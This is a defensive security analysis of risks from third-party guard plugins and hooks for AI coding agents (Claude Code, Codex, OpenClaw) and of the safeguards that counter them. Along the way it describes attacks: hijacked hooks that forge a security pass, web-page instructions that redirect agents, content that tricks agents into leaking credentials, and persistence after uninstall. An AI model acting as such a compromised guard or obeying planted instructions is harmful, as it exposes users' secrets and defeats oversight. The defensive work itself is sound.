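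Agents have somewhat safer update defaults than browsers. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, whereas Claude Code automatically updates plugins from third-party marketplaces only if the user turns this on. This default doesn't help with a remote gateway, which can change without the user installing an update.

Agent add-ons, like browser extensions, can also change owners. Many come from individuals who may lose interest, as Xu did, and AIR Security has reported that repositories behind skills in use changed owners. A buyer who obtains a guard's publishing account also gets its users' trust and any hooks they have already approved.

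### Where agents are worse off

A browser runs extensions in a sandbox and limits them to declared permissions. An extension normally can't read arbitrary files on disk or start other programs. If an update needs permissions that would trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, by contrast, loaded newly added hooks after a plugin update without asking the user.

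Chrome's permission check did not stop the harm at Cyberhaven or Urban VPN, because both extensions already had all the permissions the new code needed. The sandbox still limited the harm. Cyberhaven's attackers could take cookies and Facebook data from the browser, but the extension gave them no ordinary way to search the disk for server keys or private documents. A hijacked hook running under the user's account could search for both, unless something else confined it.

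Recovery is also easier in a browser. Removing an extension ends its access, although a thief can keep using stolen cookies until the account owner ends those sessions. A malicious hook in an agent plugin may have started a separate program or saved new permission rules, and either can remain after the user uninstalls the plugin.

Google can also disable an extension remotely. A user on the Wilders Security forum reported that Chrome had disabled both Nano extensions as malware, with no way to turn them back on. By contrast, when Vercel and GitHub removed the malicious Paperclip skills, users had to delete the installed copies by hand. Google doesn't always disable extensions promptly, however. *How malicious extensions hide running arbitrary code* (2023) describes a case in which Google had removed most of 34 reported extensions from the store but had apparently left the installed copies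 running.

Agents also follow written instructions, which gives an attacker another way to cause harm. AIR changed what thousands of agents did by rewriting a web page, without touching the skill. Instructions are less reliable than code for an attacker, because a model may refuse them, while a browser just runs malicious code. But many scanners catch fewer attacks in instructions than in code, so an attacker may accept some refusals for a better chance of getting past the registry.

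A remote guard, which checks tool calls on its publisher's servers, would be harder to expose than Urban VPN was. Koi could recognise Urban VPN's copying of users' AI conversations as suspicious because a VPN has no need to send them to its owner. A remote guard must send tool calls to its publisher to provide its advertised service. A researcher who examined the plugin would find it working as described, and any resale would happen on servers that the researcher couldn't inspect.

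### Where the comparison may mislead

The harm an add-on can do depends on what it can reach, so one with full user privileges is not necessarily more dangerous than one in a browser sandbox. A guard for an agent on a disposable test machine may be able to read only one project's files, while a browser extension with access to every website can read its user's bank account, email and medical records. Many people outside software development have more sensitive data in their browser than in anything an agent touches.

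Urban VPN's extensions also had far more users, with about 8 million installations compared with roughly 3,900 current ones on Skill Vetter's page. The browser totals therefore don't carry over directly to agent guards. But a smaller user base doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a single developer's credentials can expose many other people.

These cases also can't be used to estimate the yearly chance that a protective extension becomes malicious, because they don't show how many remained benign over the same years. Cyberhaven's attackers targeted extension developers in several industries, so the case isn't evidence that protective tools attract more attacks than other extensions.

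Urban VPN's business may also be unusual, because it gave its service away and its affiliate sold data about what people do online. A company that pays for an agent guard can write limits on data use into the contract and sue if the vendor breaks them. Urban VPN is most comparable to a free guard from a small publisher, whose users may have no contract beyond a privacy policy that the publisher can rewrite.

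## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Technical safeguards can keep releases like the hijacked LiteLLM ones off a customer's machines. A contract can't do that, although it gives the customer someone to sue. Most technical safeguards work against only some of the four routes to harm. The evidence for them comes mostly from past incidents and laboratory tests, and none of it compares users who adopted a safeguard with users who didn't.

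### The harness's own permissions

The harness's own permission rules don't require the user to trust another publisher, who could turn hostile or have an account stolen. The user already depends on the harness maker, so q, the yearly chance of a compromised add-on, stays at zero.

Codex already includes much of what commercial policy checkers sell, though many buyers may not realise it. An administrator can forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it. If several rules apply, Codex follows the most restrictive one. A sample rule in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* forbids the standard Unix delete command and suggests a safer one. Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer, which follows a policy the administrator writes in ordinary prose. The policy could, for example, treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing sites as high risk.

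Claude Code has rules that allow an action, deny it or make Claude Code ask first. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, a project's shared settings override a user's personal ones, but each teammate can override the shared settings with a local file. An organisation's managed settings rank above all of these, so a team that wants a rule to bind everyone should put it there.

Fixed rules don't account for context. A rule against deletion blocks a clean-up the user asked for, while a model acting as a judge can compare the command with the task. Built-in rules can also have gaps. For example, Codex administrators can block reads of chosen files, but on native Windows the block doesn't cover programs the agent starts from a shell.

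### Pinning to a verified version

Pinning an add-on to one version blocks later releases, so it protects against hijacks and changes by the owner. It doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious, and it keeps that version's defects.

Past incidents are good evidence for pinning. Installations pinned to an older LiteLLM version didn't receive the malicious releases in March, and projects that had pinned Trivy's Action to a full commit kept running the original code. Plugin4Shell showed that the harness also has to verify the pin, which Claude Code and Codex now do.

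OpenClaw advises users to "prefer pinned versions", but as of May 2026 its installer didn't pin them by default. Its pinning option works only for npm packages, not for plugins from a marketplace or a Git repository. To pin a Git plugin, the user has to name an exact version or commit.

In OpenClaw, a user can also "pin" a plugin to a label such as "beta", and updates follow whatever release the publisher puts under that label. The attackers who altered Trivy's Actions moved labels of this kind. A stored fingerprint is safer because OpenClaw checks npm packages against it. If a package no longer matches, OpenClaw shows the old and new values and asks for confirmation, and unattended updates stop unless someone has set a policy to continue. Few users could tell from two long strings whether the change was harmful, but the prompt would alert them to check.

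### A seven-day wait

Suppose a team installs a release only after it has been public for seven days. The table applies that rule to six earlier cases.

| Release | Time until removal or discovery | Would a seven-day wait have kept it out? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| guardrails-ai, May 2026 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
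| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | About a day | Yes |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | About three weeks | No |
| Urban VPN, July 2025 | 159 days | No |

A one-day wait would also have kept out the four hijacked releases, though with less than two hours to spare in Cyberhaven's case. A one-week wait would have done very little against Urban VPN. Users would have received the new code on 16 July, and it could then have copied their AI conversations for 152 days instead of 159. A wait of more than five months would have been long enough, but it would have delayed every security fix by the same amount.

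The four successes probably make the method look more effective than it is, because an attack noticed within hours is more likely to become a case report than one nobody notices.

The main drawback of waiting a week to install updates is that it delays security fixes. To illustrate with invented figures, if a guard needs an urgent fix in one year out of five, and an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting the flaw during the extra week, the wait adds a yearly risk of 0.2%. If the yearly chance of a hijack is 1% and the hijacked release stays up for two and a half hours, a machine that updates once a day has about a 10.6% chance of fetching it, so the wait avoids a yearly risk of only about 0.1%. If the release stays up for a full day, the wait avoids almost the whole 1%. Whether the wait reduces overall risk therefore depends on how often the machine updates and how quickly the publisher notices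 a hijack.

Letting urgent fixes through early would remove most of this drawback, but someone has to recognise them. Anthropic didn't mention the flaw in its release notes for the version that fixed Plugin4Shell, and an attacker can label a malicious release "security fix". A person should read the changes before making an exception.

A waiting period also works only if someone else examines the release first. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered after the malware crashed the computer of someone who had received it. If everyone waited a week, only scanners and researchers would examine new releases during that time. That may be enough for a popular package, but a safety add-on with forty users could go unexamined all week. An attacker who expects the delay can also write code that stays inactive for eight days.

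A waiting period before installing an add-on has to start when its files last changed. A rule based on the version's age would have let in the malicious code that Trivy's old version labels pointed to. A remote gateway may have no release date to count from.

Users can delay updates manually. In Claude Code, they can leave automatic updates off for third-party marketplaces. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* notes that administrators can also control automatic updates through managed settings. In OpenClaw, users can postpone running the plugin update command. Updating OpenClaw itself may also update plugins, but not those pinned to an exact version.

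### Fresh approval for new and changed hooks

Requiring approval for each new hook protects against an update that gives a harmless plugin new powers. The HookPry study puts the attack success rate at zero under this defence, but that figure is assumed. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites real attacks in which three malicious npm packages installed hooks in Claude Code. The hooks then ran every time someone reopened a compromised project.

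Codex is the only one of the three harnesses known to require this approval for every ordinary hook. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex skips a changed hook until the user has reviewed it, so an update that changes the definition of a guard's hook disables the guard until someone approves the change. Codex prints a warning at startup, but nobody may see it on an unattended build machine. Keeping the approved version in use until the user accepts the new one would avoid this gap, and a team can do that by pinning.

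Approving a hook does not stop its script from changing later, and a project or plugin can start programs without using hooks at all. Datadog Security Labs showed that Codex started a project's tool server as soon as the user trusted the project, before the first prompt and with no second review. In Claude Code, the researchers used a project's environment settings to make the harness run one of the project's programs instead of a standard tool. An approval step for hooks should therefore also cover tool servers, environment settings and scripts.

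### Running the add-on with less access

Confinement is the only safeguard on the list that limits the damage from all four routes, because it doesn't depend on recognising the problem first. An add-on that can't reach any secrets can't steal them, whoever controls it, but it can still approve a bad action or miss one.

HookPry's results on Codex are the best evidence that confinement works. Remote-control attacks started in 62.5% of cases but none succeeded, which Li and colleagues attribute to restrictions of this kind. Most attempts to collect credentials still succeeded, because reading a password doesn't require network access. The remote-control result comes from at most 16 runs, so it shows that restrictions can work but not how reliably.

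Ge argues for isolation by the operating system, because an attacker might use text to get a language model to ignore a rule, but that wouldn't work on an operating system. In Ge's prototype, the sandbox, access tokens and audit log together added only about 18 milliseconds to a call. The delay might be longer in real deployments, for which Ge recommends a stronger form of isolation than the prototype used.

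The access a guard needs depends on its type. A local policy checker can work without a network connection or any passwords. A remote classifier needs a network connection, but a firewall can limit its connections to its own service. An OpenClaw native plugin has to run inside the main process, so the practical option is to put the whole harness in a container that holds only what the current job needs.

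The harness's network controls may not apply to the guard. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's domain list starts from the sites an administrator allows. OpenAI describes the list as a limit on the agent's sandboxed commands, while hooks have the permissions of the Codex process. A team should test whether the list also blocks the guard's connections.

### Keeping the original result

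If the harness keeps the original result beside the version a hook has altered, someone can later spot a forgery such as the fake security pass in the HookPry study. This helps against malicious, hijacked and defective add-ons, though usually after the harm has begun.

Li and colleagues recommend the practice but didn't test it. Claude Code's telemetry includes the originals, but they help only organisations that collect the telemetry and compare the two versions. In Codex, a hook can replace a result with its own feedback, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention keeping a copy of the original.

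Storing original results raises a privacy objection, because some guards alter results to remove passwords or customer data, and the store would keep exactly what the guard removed. A sensible compromise is to record that the guard changed the result, hold the original for a short time, and keep it where neither the agent nor the guard can read it.

### Organisation-wide allowlists

An allowlist stops employees from installing unknown add-ons, so it works mainly against those that are malicious from the start. It does not protect against an approved add-on that is later hijacked.

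Claude Code's controls are fairly complete. Anthropic lets an organisation restrict which marketplaces its users can add. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes a setting that blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except those in plugins the organisation itself has switched on. Another setting makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project settings, which should also neutralise any rules a hostile hook has saved there. PromptArmor sells help with these policies.

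One gap is that managed settings apply to sessions in Anthropic's cloud only if the organisation delivers the settings through Anthropic's console. A settings file on the employee's laptop has no effect on those sessions.

Codex can also restrict hooks to those an administrator supplies, but the organisation has to deliver the scripts itself. For tool servers, OpenAI checks each server's name and its start command or web address against an approved list. It doesn't check the program's contents, so a hijacked server would still pass if those details stayed the same.

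Codex can also run without the allowlist. When an organisation manages its rules through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex uses a valid local copy if it has one and otherwise tries to fetch the rules. If that fails, it continues without them. An organisation that can't accept this can also install the rules on each machine.

The table gives what each harness offers, based on documentation and tests from March to November 2026.

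| Safeguard | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenClaw |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Built-in permissions | Rules to allow, ask or deny | Command rules, sandbox modes, automatic reviewer | Approval policies; a sandbox that was off by default in March |
| Verified pin | Yes, if the marketplace sets one | Yes, if the marketplace sets one | On request; not for marketplace plugins |
| Waiting period | By hand | Not established | By hand |
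| Approval of changed hooks | None in Li and colleagues' test | Yes, for the hook's definition | Confirmation when an npm package's fingerprint changes |
| Confined add-ons | Hooks normally have the user's privileges | Hooks have Codex's privileges | Native plugins run in the main process |
| Original results | In telemetry | No preserved copy documented | Plugin can rewrite before storage |
| Organisation-wide lists | Marketplaces, hooks, permission rules, tool servers | Hooks, tool servers, commands, network domains | Plugin allow and deny lists |

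### A small team considers a policy checker

Five developers who use Claude Code want to know whether to install a plugin they found in an open registry. The plugin checks each command against written rules.

A team deciding whether to install a third-party safety plugin should first list the actions it wants to prevent. Suppose there are ten, and Claude Code's own rules can handle eight. The other two depend on context. For example, a database change might be allowed only while a maintenance ticket is open. The team could write a short hook for these two and avoid relying on a third-party publisher. The plugin is worth considering only if the team can't maintain its own hook, or if the plugin does something substantially better.

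Next, the team checks who can release a new version, whether the repository has recently changed owners, and whether the registry page links elsewhere for the actual software. Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher and reading the source files line by line. Reading every line is realistic for a plugin with a few hundred lines and no dependencies. If this plugin has forty dependencies, the team can't read everything, which is a good reason to choose a simpler one.

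A safety add-on's permissions should match its job. A local policy checker needs the proposed command and the rules. It has no obvious need to read results or the conversation, approve actions, or contact a server, and the publisher should be able to explain why it needs any of these permissions. On OpenClaw, a full inspection of a plugin's hooks loads its code, so reviewers should run the inspection on a test machine.

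The team then tests the plugin in a disposable container with fake credentials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* on 3,156 skills that a first scan had flagged as suspicious. They planted fake keys in environment variables, configuration files and program arguments, each with a marker unique to the skill. They ran every skill three times on ordinary tasks and three times on content designed to trick the agent into revealing the keys.

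The test flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers judged 907 of them (64%) harmless, mostly because the skill had a declared reason to use the credential, and classed 437 as careless and 83 as malicious. Planted credentials therefore show where a secret went, but a person still has to decide whether it should have gone there. A local policy checker has no reason to send a key anywhere, so the team should reject the checker if a marked key appears in its network traffic.

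The team should also look for marked keys in the plugin's printed output. In Chen and colleagues' study, 73.5% of the security problems in carelessly written skills came from printed output, which harnesses pass to the model. Even a guard written in good faith could expose passwords this way if it prints every command it checks.

The developers can use the same container to test the guard by trying the forbidden actions, and by crashing it on purpose to see whether the harness then lets calls through. They should also copy their settings files before installation and compare the copies with the files afterwards. A clean test doesn't rule out code that waits for a date or a signal. Chen and colleagues' runs could have missed such code because each lasted at most two minutes.

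If the plugin passes, the team pins it to the full hash of the commit they tested, turns off automatic updates and makes sure every machine has a Claude Code version that verifies pins. They can use managed settings to turn this plugin on for everyone and block hooks from all other plugins.

Reviewing updates will probably be the largest continuing cost. With the earlier invented figures, the guard prevents $600 in expected losses per machine each year, or $3,000 for five machines. If a review takes two hours at $75 an hour, it costs $150. Weekly reviews would cost $7,800 a year, far more than the guard saves. Monthly reviews would cost $1,800 and leave a net benefit of $1,200, while quarterly reviews would cost $600 and leave $2,400. The team should prefer a plugin that changes rarely and skip most releases unless they contain a fix it needs.

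### If the plugin proves malicious

Uninstalling the plugin isn't enough. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that set up scheduled jobs, which kept the attackers' connection alive after the user removed the skill. The team should disconnect the affected machines and look for scheduled jobs, unfamiliar programs, new hooks and saved permission rules. Claude Code keeps its five most recent configuration backups, which may show what changed, although malware with the user's privileges could have altered them too. Reinstalling the operating system is safer than trying to find everything the malware left behind. On OpenClaw, the team should also restart the main process, because code already in memory can keep running after its files are deleted.

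The plugin had the developers' own privileges, so the team should assume that it copied every credential their accounts could read and every secret that appeared in a tool call. They should replace these from a clean machine, in roughly this order:

1. Credentials that can create other credentials or release software, such as those for cloud administration, source repositories and package registries.
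2. Server keys, database passwords and other cloud credentials from environment variables and configuration files.
3. The model provider's API key, the harness's sign-in session and any passwords stored for tool servers.
4. Browser sessions and saved passwords, if the browser ran under the same account.

Account owners also need to revoke the old credentials and remove any outside applications they don't recognise. The attackers at Cyberhaven needed no password because they used an approved application. Deleting a leaked key from a repository doesn't make the key safe, because copies may survive elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies.

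If a malicious guard plugin has only run in a container with false credentials, there may be no credentials to replace. This is a strong argument for keeping a new guard plugin in such a container for its first few weeks.

### What general guidance leaves open

NIST, the US standards institute, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, cover these risks in general terms. Li and colleagues point to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and OWASP's guidance on AI agents, which between them cover poisoning, attacks through the supply chain, the misuse of tools, and code that runs when nobody meant it to. None of these four categories distinguishes security tools from other plugins.

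For supply-chain risks, it is reasonable to treat a guard like any other package. The attackers behind the guardrails-ai and LiteLLM releases didn't need the packages' safety functions, and pinning protects a guard as well as it protects other packages. Giving software only the privileges it needs helps less, because a guard can need more power than any other add-on. It therefore makes sense to review guards more strictly than calendar plugins.

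### Who should carry the burden

Harness makers leave many safety decisions to users. OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to open only projects they trust, and Anthropic advises reading a plugin's details before installing it. This approach is defensible. Only users know what is on their machines and whether they want a guard to send their commands to an outside company. An open platform also lets people install unusual tools without a vendor's permission, and more approval prompts would add to the fatigue that leads people to install guards.

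Datadog Security Labs argues that deciding what to trust can be impossible, because a reviewer has to check every place an attack could be hidden and missing one is enough to let it through. Datadog benefits from this argument because it sells a product that watches agents for malicious behaviour, but its tests support the argument. A user who had carefully checked a project for hooks would still have missed both attacks Datadog demonstrated.

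One competent review by a registry could replace thousands of hurried reviews by users of a popular guard, and a registry can remove a bad release for everybody. But a registry can't inspect the inside of a remote gateway, and stricter scanning produces false alarms, especially about legitimate security tools. Requiring a review before every release would also delay urgent fixes.

Li and colleagues place more of the responsibility for security on harness makers. They want harnesses to ask for approval of each changed hook, tie a plugin's signature to the code it runs, and limit the plugin's privileges. The repair of Plugin4Shell showed that a harness maker can do this once for all users. The objection is that a company with tight control over add-ons could favour its own. Anthropic, for example, publishes a security plugin and also runs the marketplaces where competing plugins appear.

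That objection is much stronger against letting a harness maker choose which guards people may use than against requiring it to verify files and report changes. Users can't reliably add those protections from outside the harness, so harness makers should provide them. Registries should review contents and act quickly on reports, and they have the least excuse when a skill such as omnicogg stays available for two months after a public warning. Users would still have to decide whether they need the guard and what it may access, but that is much easier than auditing its code.
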